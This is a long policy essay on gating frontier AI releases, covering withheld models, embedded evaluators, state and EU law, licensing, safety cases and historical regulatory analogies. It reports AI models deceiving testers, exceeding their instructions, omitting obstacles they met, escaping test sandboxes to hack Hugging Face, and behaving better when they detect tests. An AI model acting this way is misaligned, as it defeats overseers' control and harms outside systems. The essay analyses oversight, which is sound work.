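On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model due out in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests found high levels of deception, and that the model went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this useful quality against unauthorised behaviour.

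This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer holding back a finished frontier model for safety reasons, and it shows that a voluntary gate can stop a release. But OpenAI set the safety standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders had little way to tell how close the decision was. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over safety. A company might find it harder to hold back a model with less public scrutiny.

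Users lost little from the delay. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new model scored about the same as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work.

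Jain had also said that development must be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, follows this idea through three stages:

1. **Research.** OpenAI trains models in sealed environments without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. For research jobs, staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).
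2. **Use inside the company.** OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors what it does.
3. **Release.** OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misaligned behaviour on a large scale.

OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The requirements it describes cover much more of a model's lifecycle than a test just before release would, but OpenAI can change them.

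### What outside evaluators can see, publish and block

Outsiders now check some of this work from inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's staff nearly the same access as employees (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

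OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of the arrangements show how much the terms vary:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A few models and their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents |
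| Publication | Results of its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, with nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the company may remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR will also assess OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for doing well. The fourth group, Goodfire, will examine models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

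None of the published terms let an evaluator block a release. Evaluators can put pressure on a company by publishing what they find, so limits on what they can publish matter a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

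Readers therefore have to trust METR on the details, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic. They can't check whether METR drew the right conclusion, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The rules at OpenAI are tighter in some respects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the six Apollo staff may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. But they can publish what an OpenAI employee tells them in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

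*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce takes no payment, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full, unredacted findings. People with authority over OpenAI will therefore see results that the public will not, including results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

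Some critics think these arrangements are too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but pointed out that the November terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged on September 12. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

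Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and Anthropic's promise not to veto reports addresses part of the criticism. The objection about authority still stands, though. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot remove them.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to write the companies' safety frameworks into law. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new legislation increasingly uses them to hold developers accountable. The three main laws require different things:

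| Law | What large developers must do | What the government can do | Kind of rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | Mostly a duty to disclose |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Seek fines | Mostly a duty to disclose |
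| The EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, and assess and reduce their risks | Evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers | A safety duty, with a power to stop sales |

New York's legislature approved a bill in June 2025 that would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature later agreed to remove that ban and bring the law closer to California's.

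SB 53 is slightly stronger than a pure duty to disclose because a developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If the framework requires certain safeguards before a model is released, the state can enforce that. But the developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

Companies can also put their more ambitious promises in a separate document from the one they use to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework describes its own approach, which may go further. The documents Anthropic uses to address the laws likewise include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It is therefore unclear whether a state could penalise either company for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy.

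The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. But developers can launch a model without the Commission's permission, and in this respect the system is closer to American car regulation than to drug approval.

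Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. This is formally a gate, but the developer itself checks whether the model passes.

The closest the US federal government has come to gating a particular release is a request. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, customer by customer, because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A request can work quickly when a company wants to stay on good terms with the government, but it gives the public no stated condition to check the release against.

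### Models that nobody has released

A rule that applies at release does not cover what happens before then. Developers use new models internally for months to write code and run experiments, and they test some of them with safeguards deliberately reduced. In 2026, some models got out of the environments used for those tests.

The best-known case happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and then into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

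A release gate would not have stopped this, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. The Critical threshold does cover development, but it depends on someone noticing in time how capable a model is, and OpenAI was running the tests partly to find that out.

OpenAI tightened its rules for research only after the break-in. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and security. In October, after a series of incidents, OpenAI stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

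Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model is not enough. A misaligned model might do serious damage inside the company, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model alone won't reveal gaps in those controls. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so their good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

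Companies' practices varied even before these incidents. Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether outside safety tests came before broad internal use of a model. The answers included that they did, that only some did, and that they came afterwards.

The laws only partly close this gap. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they do not need permission for that use. In Europe, the law may soon become clearer. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

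### Licences before release

Under a licensing law, a developer would have to convince a government agency that a model was safe enough before releasing it, much as a drug company has to convince the FDA. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 plan for approval regulation, is one version. The main attraction is that developers would no longer verify the safety of their own models.

The most serious objection is that the agency might not know what evidence to require. Anthropic could not determine whether its models had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, even with full access to them and a long laboratory trial. An agency would face the same uncertainty. It might keep every new model off the market if it insisted on clear proof, but if it accepted quick tests, its approval would be little evidence that a model was safe.

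Supporters can reply that someone already has to decide under this uncertainty, and that at present it is the company that profits from release. An agency could also approve a model in stages, starting with a few customers, which would partly answer another objection, that delay does harm. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help people find and fix security flaws before attackers have equally good tools. A licence that gave hospitals, banks and software companies early access to a model would waste much less of that period than one that held the model back from everyone.

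A licence required only at release would still not cover internal use, so a licence meant to prevent something like the Hugging Face break-in would have to apply before training or testing. The agency would then have to judge a model before it was finished, and it would need staff who understood the company's security as well as its models.

OpenAI has proposed stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments, but it has not proposed a licence. These evaluations could produce much better evidence, but they would gate a release only if a bad result stopped it.

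### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer without requiring a particular safeguard. The developer makes a claim, such as "this model will not work against us in secret", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Regulators and companies in aviation and nuclear power already use this method.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

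The four claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI show how such an argument fits together:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
2. Strong tests do not get the model to try subversion.
3. The model has not tried it during use inside the company.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, monitors would detect it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model made three attempts at subversion and the monitors had an independent 90 percent chance of catching each one, they would miss all three only once in 1,000 cases. With a 20 percent chance, they would miss all three about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), so a clean record would mean very little.

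Critics can object that a developer will usually find a persuasive argument for a product it wants to sell. A long document may also make a weak case look rigorous. Outside review is the obvious remedy, and Transluce's access to OpenAI's safety documents is a small step toward it. Writing a safety case does force the company to state its assumptions, so a reviewer can find any that are wrong. Whether a weak safety case stops a release depends on who has to approve it.

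### Shared limits on capability

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed capability limits, each with its own safety check, that would apply to several developers at once. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

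The argument for shared limits is that a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, which is the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its own policy. The company would lose much less if its rivals had to stop at the same point. OpenAI has also said that it will work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and will argue for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

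A shared limit needs a shared measure. OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i, then over N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

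Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last worry is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, where OpenAI now most wants monitoring.

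Kaplan objected to the measure, not to the idea of a limit, and OpenAI had not suggested using perplexity alone. A mix of tests would be harder to game, but it would give companies more room to argue about whether a model had exceeded the limit. The proposal also leaves open who would check the figures. If each company reported its own, a rival that suspected cheating would have little reason to stop.

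### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to a November report in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw AI systems that far exceed human ability or have certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

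Supporters of a ban can argue that if nobody knows how to show that such a system is safe, a gate has the same effect as a ban for now, and that lenient tests make a gate easier to evade. A ban would also cover development inside companies, which the release rules do not.

Reason's main objection was that the bill's definition of precursors would make some of today's AI illegal. This is partly a drafting problem, but a hard one, because legislators who want to stop a dangerous system before it exists have to name warning signs, and useful products may already show some of them. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. That avoids outlawing most current products, but the law would have to specify how much AI help is allowed, since AI already writes much of the leading developers' code.

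## What made the conditions hold or fail

The first table shows how each historical rule worked. Where deployment did not have to wait for the safety feature, the last column lists who lost out if the feature was delayed.

| Case | Kind of rule | Did the feature exist at the start? | Who had to supply it | Verifier | Who could waive the rule | Who bore the cost of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
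| Locks in NATO Europe | Ordered retrofit | Nearly | Weapons laboratories | The military, with some visits from Congress | The president | The public, through added risk |
| Minuteman locks | Addition with no condition on deployment | Yes | Defense Department | Strategic Air Command (SAC) | SAC, in practice | The public, through added risk |
| New drugs | Gate on proof | No | Drug companies | FDA | FDA and Congress | Companies and patients |
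| Seat belt interlock | Dated mandate | Yes | Carmakers | Carmakers, then NHTSA | NHTSA and Congress | Nobody |
| Air bags | Dated mandate | In an early form | Carmakers | Carmakers, then NHTSA | Transportation Department | Crash victims |
| Weakened bacteria | Gate on a device | No | Biologists | NIH | NIH | Researchers |
| Swedish reactors | Gate on proof | In outline | Reactor owners | Cabinet and inspectorate | Cabinet and parliament | Reactor owners |
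| Californian reactors | Gate on a technology | No | Federal government | State commission and a federal agency | State legislature | Utilities |
| Deepwater drilling | Gate on proof | Partly | Oil companies | BOEMRE | Interior Department | Companies and rig workers |
| 737 MAX alerts | Dated mandate for new designs | Yes | Boeing | FAA | Congress | Boeing and airlines, without the waiver |
| Train control | Dated mandate with retrofit | Partly | Railroads | Federal Railroad Administration | Congress | Passengers |
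| Smart guns | Mandate triggered by availability | No | Any gun maker | New Jersey's attorney general | State legislature | Victims of accidental shootings |
| Drunk-driving detection | Mandate awaiting a standard | No | Carmakers and sensor makers | NHTSA | NHTSA until 2027, and Congress | Crash victims |

The second table gives the results on the four tests.

| Case | Did deployment wait? | Did the feature arrive? | Did it work in real use? | Was the harm avoided worth the delay? |
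| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locks in NATO Europe | No, apart from a partial freeze | Yes, over many years | Unclear | Almost no delay |
| Minuteman locks | No | Yes | Not until 1977 | No delay |
| New drugs | Yes | For a minority of drugs | Yes, on the whole | Yes for thalidomide, uncertain for the 1962 rules |
| Seat belt interlock | No | Yes | Partly, until drivers disabled it | No delay |
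| Air bags | No | Yes, after about 20 years | Yes, but they also killed nearly 300 people | Cars did not wait, and the late feature probably cost thousands of lives |
| Weakened bacteria | Yes, about two years | Yes | Yes, against a danger that proved small | Little gained and little lost |
| Swedish reactors | Yes, from months to a few years | The plan did, the repository has not | Not yet tested | Unclear |
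| Californian reactors | Yes, since 1976 | No | Not applicable | Unclear |
| Deepwater drilling | Yes, nine months including the ban | Yes | In exercises only | Probably, if it shortens a later spill |
| 737 MAX alerts | No, Congress waived the rule | No | Not applicable | Unknown |
| Train control | No | Yes, five years late | Probably | Trains did not wait, and people died in the meantime |
| Smart guns | No | Yes, but only after repeal | Unproven | No delay |
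| Drunk-driving detection | No | Not yet | Not applicable | Too early to judge |

Deployment waited under all five gates and under none of the other rules. This is nearly true by definition, and counting cases can't show much more because these well-known ones are an unusual sample. Comparing pairs of similar cases is more informative, as long as the two do not differ in too many other ways.

### Who can meet the condition

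Within a year of each other, Sweden and California made new reactors depend on a solution for nuclear waste. Sweden's reactor owners could meet the condition themselves and had a plan ready by the end of 1977. California's utilities needed the federal government to act, but it never did.

But Sweden also asked for much less. It accepted a plan, while California required a demonstrated technology. If Sweden had insisted on a working repository, the reactors under its law would never have received fuel, even though their owners were the ones building it. The difficulty of the condition could explain the whole difference between the two cases, so we can't tell from them alone what caused it.

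A condition can depend on an outsider if whoever imposes it can make the outsider act, as happened with catalytic converters. Leaded petrol ruins a catalyst, and carmakers did not control what petrol stations sold, so they could not have met the exhaust limits alone. But the government that set the limits also regulated the fuel. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes that in 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to require unleaded petrol for new cars with converters. California had no such power over federal waste policy.

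### Whether supplying the feature pays

An oil company could get its drilling permit by arranging for a capping stack, whereas a gun maker that brought a smart gun to market would have ended the sale of ordinary handguns in New Jersey, including its own.

The technologies were not equally hard to develop, however. The oil industry mostly adapted parts it already used, while Biofire spent more than seven years on its gun. Yet technical difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because Biofire now has a finished gun on sale and still stays off New Jersey's roster to avoid angering dealers. But the large manufacturers stayed away from smart guns even after the state repealed the mandate, so the bad incentive was only part of the reason the guns remained rare.

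### Whether the operator wants it

The US government put locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe and on its Minuteman missiles in the same decade. Generals in Europe came to support the locks, while Strategic Air Command set its Minuteman codes to zero. The comparison is limited because members of Congress had visited the European bases, allied crews worked there, and less is known about how units in Europe handled their codes.

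SAC began using real codes for its Minuteman missiles in 1977 because it wanted to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. The command and the missiles were the same as before, but SAC's own interests had changed. American drivers who unplugged their seat sensors behaved much as SAC had before 1977. If a rule covers only installation, the operator decides whether to use the feature.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI researchers could learn from past disasters, argues that people can evaluate safety only in the context of use. It also points out that safety features can lead operators to take more risks. In Europe, the locks similarly made generals more willing to put nuclear weapons close to the front.

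### Whether anyone can measure it

The NIH and NHTSA cases differ in too many ways to show how much measurement matters. NIH could certify a weakened strain of bacteria because its standard was a number, one surviving cell in 100 million, and a laboratory could count the survivors. Congress gave NHTSA a number too, the legal alcohol limit, but the agency still has no full test procedure for a drunk-driving sensor and is waiting for a sensor accurate enough to test. That sensor will also have to work in nearly every driver's car without bothering the driver, while the weakened bacteria only had to suit trained biologists who badly wanted to use them.

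Steamboats provide a better comparison, because Congress regulated the same machine three times. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on lessons for AI, describes the sequence:

- **1838:** Inspectors had to make sure that boilers were safe and lifeboats "suitable", but the law defined neither word. Local judges chose the inspectors, who could not have a financial interest in building steamboats. Many people who understood boilers did have one, so judges struggled to find qualified inspectors. In July 1852 at least 70 people died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay*, which carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats.
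- **1852:** A new law listed permitted boiler materials and required a test in which inspectors filled the boiler with water under pressure. Local officials still did the inspecting. In 1865 the *Sultana*, grossly overloaded and with a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed probably more than 1,700 people.
- **1871:** Congress created a central inspection service whose inspectors had to meet uniform qualifications. They could also limit the number of passengers. Congress did not need to overhaul steamboat safety again.

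Famous wrecks are weak evidence of how many lives each law saved, but the order of events suggests that a defined test was not enough until a central body applied it.

Measurement can also determine which feature a regulator requires. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) reports that NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was feasible, which is hard to get for something nobody has installed. The Sixth Circuit rejected most of the first passive restraint rule because of its crash-test dummies, but it left the interlock option in place because testing an interlock does not require a dummy. The decision helped put interlocks, the device the public liked least, into millions of cars.

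### Whether one company can ask for an exemption

Boeing had more than 1,000 orders for two unfinished airliner models when it sought a waiver from Congress. A drug company has also spent heavily by the time it applies for approval, but Congress leaves the decision about a particular drug to the FDA. The comparison is loose, because an airliner supports far more jobs than most drugs and the cockpit alerts were only one part of a plane the FAA was examining anyway.

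Congress, facing a threat to jobs, waived the alerting condition for the MAX 7, but engineers at the FAA still made Boeing redesign the anti-ice system, and the plane waited more than three and a half years. The company, the plane and the money at stake were the same in both decisions, which suggests that it mattered who decided. The danger from the anti-ice system may also have been plainer.

The Swedish case supports the idea that money already spent matters most when politicians can waive a condition. Barsebäck 2, the only reactor that was complete when the law passed, got a special exception because two of the governing parties insisted on it.

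### Whether users put up with it

The interlock was probably more effective than air bags while it lasted. At the end of 1974, use of lap and shoulder belts together was still 36 percentage points higher in interlock cars than in 1973 cars. If belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent, the difference would prevent about 16 percent of front-seat deaths (0.36 × 0.45), compared with 11 percent for air bags. This overstates the interlock's advantage somewhat, because some people in the older cars wore only a lap belt.

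Mashaw and Harfst report that the interlock's defenders expected it to save as many as 10,000 lives a year, which was too optimistic given the tampering. About 23,000 people died in front seats in 1982. At that rate, a 16 percent reduction would save about 3,700 lives a year once every car had the device. That was still a large benefit, and it was lost because drivers noticed the interlock on every trip.

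A safety device has to be tolerable, but what people will tolerate changes over time. Air bags required no action from the driver, yet they were unpopular at first. Lee and colleagues point out that General Motors' early air bag cars did not need an interlock, and buyers still bought only about 10,000 of them. Air bags succeeded later, when buyers cared more about safety. Drivers today also accept long seat belt alarms that Congress would not let NHTSA require in 1974.

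### Evidence from technology forcing

Gerard and Lave argue that the regulatory process, rather than cost or technical complexity, explains why air bags lagged so far behind catalytic converters. The MAX 7 case fits this argument, since its outcome depended on who could grant relief.

The patent study by Lee and colleagues covered 2,108 American patents on emission control and 6,357 on car safety from 1968 to 1998. Patenting in both areas rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s, when regulators eased off, and rose again in the 1990s. Companies patented more safety technology after spending on safety devices had risen, allowing for the overall trend in car patents. This held for air bags but not for seat belts. Spending had no detectable effect on emission-control patenting, but that patenting was unusually high in the 1970s and 1990s and peaked one to three years before new limits took effect.

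Spending on a device also rises when customers want it, and an unusual year can have many causes, so these results do not isolate the effect of the rules. The timing before deadlines is stronger evidence, since companies had a clear reason to finish their inventions by then. The air bag result also shows that a rule may encourage invention long before the device is installed in cars, since engineers kept working on air bags while successive administrations postponed the installation deadline.

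Expecting a waiver can make a company try less hard to comply. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission control. *Regulator credibility* quotes, from a 2008 book, Gerard and Lave's suggestion that Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that regulators would enforce the law.

The Clean Air Act also shows how a regulator can relax a requirement and still get the safety feature. Five manufacturers asked the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits, according to EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973). Carmakers got weaker interim limits for that year, but these were still strict enough that they installed catalysts to meet them. The 2015 train extension similarly kept up the pressure by setting milestones. Boeing's waiver, by contrast, did not require the company to work towards a modern alerting system.

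An easier way to make a condition hold is to require very little. Mashaw and Harfst found that NHTSA has mostly required technologies that carmakers were already installing or planning to install. The agency now faces few lawsuits over its rules, but many of those features might have spread without the rules.

### Who could supply AI safeguards

Developers can build some safeguards for frontier AI themselves. Anthropic, for example, built classifiers against biological and chemical misuse, and its policy worked much as a technology-forcing rule should. Protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is more like California's waste condition, because a developer probably cannot do it alone. A government that required such protection would have to help, as the EPA did with unleaded petrol.

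Nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model will not deceive its developers. A rule that required such proof might block deployment for two years, like the rule requiring weakened bacteria, or for fifty, like California's.

Capability thresholds also have a milder version of New Jersey's problem. The developer that looks hardest for a dangerous ability is the most likely to find one and have to add safeguards, which gives developers a reason not to look hard. Anthropic acted against this incentive when it added protections without being sure that its model had crossed the threshold. A law could remove the incentive by requiring the safeguards unless the developer showed that the model lacked the ability.

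*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers use nuclear history, describes a similar proposal to make developers show that certain risks stay below set limits. It finds researchers quite optimistic about adapting such safety rules to AI. That optimism seems premature while developers have no reliable way to show that the risks are below the limits.

### Whether tests can verify them

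In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) tested how stable AI safety scores are. They took 160 dangerous requests from a standard test and wrote each in 20 ways, changing details such as capital letters or punctuation but not the meaning. They gave every version to 11 models. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points across the versions, and for one by 20. These were fairly small models, so the results are weak evidence of how consistently the best current ones refuse. But a regulator who tested only one version of each request could pass a model that would fail with another.

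Air bags built to pass a 30-mile-an-hour crash test killed children in minor crashes, but investigators could establish why, and engineers could redesign the inflators. When an AI model fails after a change in punctuation, its developer may not know the cause or what else could trigger the same failure. Stanovsky and colleagues also contrast AI models with crash tests. They argue that a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres an hour should withstand a slower one, because engineers understand the physics. The air bag deaths show that passing a severe crash test does not always mean a car is safe in a milder crash.

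People who could do the checking are also scarce. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, wrote that there was no rigorous science of AI evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that a proposed federal framework relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. It also warned that Congress might override state AI laws immediately, while the replacement would take years to build. Many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, which resembles the earlier problem of finding steamboat inspectors who had no financial interest in steamboats.

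Outside testers also need access to models, and they can lose it for political reasons. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It reversed that request in October 2026, according to a newspaper report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration also has its own framework for frontier models, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, describes as licensing in practice. In mid-October the government had not published the framework and it was unclear which models it covered, so outsiders could not tell whether a developer had met its conditions.

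### Waivers and rivals abroad

A frontier AI developer would be at least as hard to refuse as Boeing. It spends heavily before release, and it can warn that a delay would help foreign competitors. Anthropic worries that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research, and it says it cannot by itself follow the recommendations it makes for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

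A national law would bind a developer's domestic rivals but not its foreign ones. In December 2026, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing, warning that a law in Britain alone could restrict access to models from overseas (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). This is a serious worry for a country that imports most of its frontier AI, but a weaker argument in the United States, where the leading developers are based and have many of their customers.

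Borders also protect people less from AI than from drugs. When the FDA kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, sales in Europe did not put Americans at risk. But a model released in one country can help someone attack a hospital in another. A national rule that delays AI deployment therefore has all the usual drawbacks of delay but only some of the usual benefits, unless other countries adopt it too.

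Users can undermine a safeguard by avoiding it. A driver who hated the seat-belt interlock in 1974 could buy an older car or unplug the sensor. If an AI model refuses a legitimate question, the user can switch to a less careful developer's model within a minute, so a safeguard with many false alarms may send customers to the developers with the weakest protections.

### Weights that nobody can recall

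A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, much as regulators grounded the MAX, but it cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. In this respect, open weights are like the bacteria that Robert Sinsheimer feared would keep multiplying after people stopped making them.

Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so they are in the same position as a Minuteman crew with the unlock code already in the launch centre. Monitoring after release cannot fix this, which makes the case for checking a model before release stronger for open weights than for hosted models. But making release wait for that check would also keep useful models from researchers and small companies, and a developer in another country could still publish similar weights.

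### Use before release

Developers use their models internally before anyone else can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that a model could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company at this stage. It noted that researchers who handle dangerous pathogens need strong security long before anyone deploys the results. By late 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked Hugging Face and three other companies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

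The gene-splicing rule is the closest historical model for frontier AI, because it covered the laboratory work itself. It worked largely because NIH funded the research and could withdraw the money. Governments lack this leverage over the leading AI developers, which rely mainly on private money.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. This would make it easier to supervise what happens before release. It would not by itself require any release to wait for a safety feature, but a supervisor already inside the company could see whether staff had switched off a safeguard, something SAC's superiors never saw.

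### The pace of change

The weakened strain took almost two years to produce, but it was still useful because *E. coli* had not changed in the meantime. AI developers, by contrast, have usually replaced a model by the time a long study of it is finished.

Thresholds also go out of date. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that the cost of such a training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The bill would then no longer have covered the same model. The state could have updated the number of operations but not the dollar figure.

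Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. They are right that a fixed threshold will fail, but one that officials can easily change is also easy to loosen. NHTSA's power to revise its own dates helped carmakers put off air bags for years. To limit this danger, the regulator could be allowed to tighten a threshold quickly but need a new law, or at least a public process, to loosen it.

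### Where the comparison breaks

The historical evidence is a poor guide to AI, partly because an AI model, unlike a drug or a capping stack, can sometimes behave better because it is being tested. A developer could therefore formally meet every condition and still have a model that behaves worse in ordinary use.

Deploying AI can also help produce the safeguards. Keeping a capable model from outside researchers may slow research on AI safety, whereas keeping a reactor idle did not slow research on waste. In most of the historical cases, people could also at least estimate the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Nobody has good statistics for the worst things an advanced AI system might do, so the fourth test depends much more on judgment.

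### The case against gating release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that a gate on public release could make AI more dangerous. In its account, the decisive moment comes inside the company, when a model does most of the work of building its successor. If that model has goals its developers did not intend, it may pass them on to the successor, which may be able to appear safe by the time anyone tests it for release. Meanwhile, the public and most officials know only the older models, and only a few people inside the company can use the newest ones.

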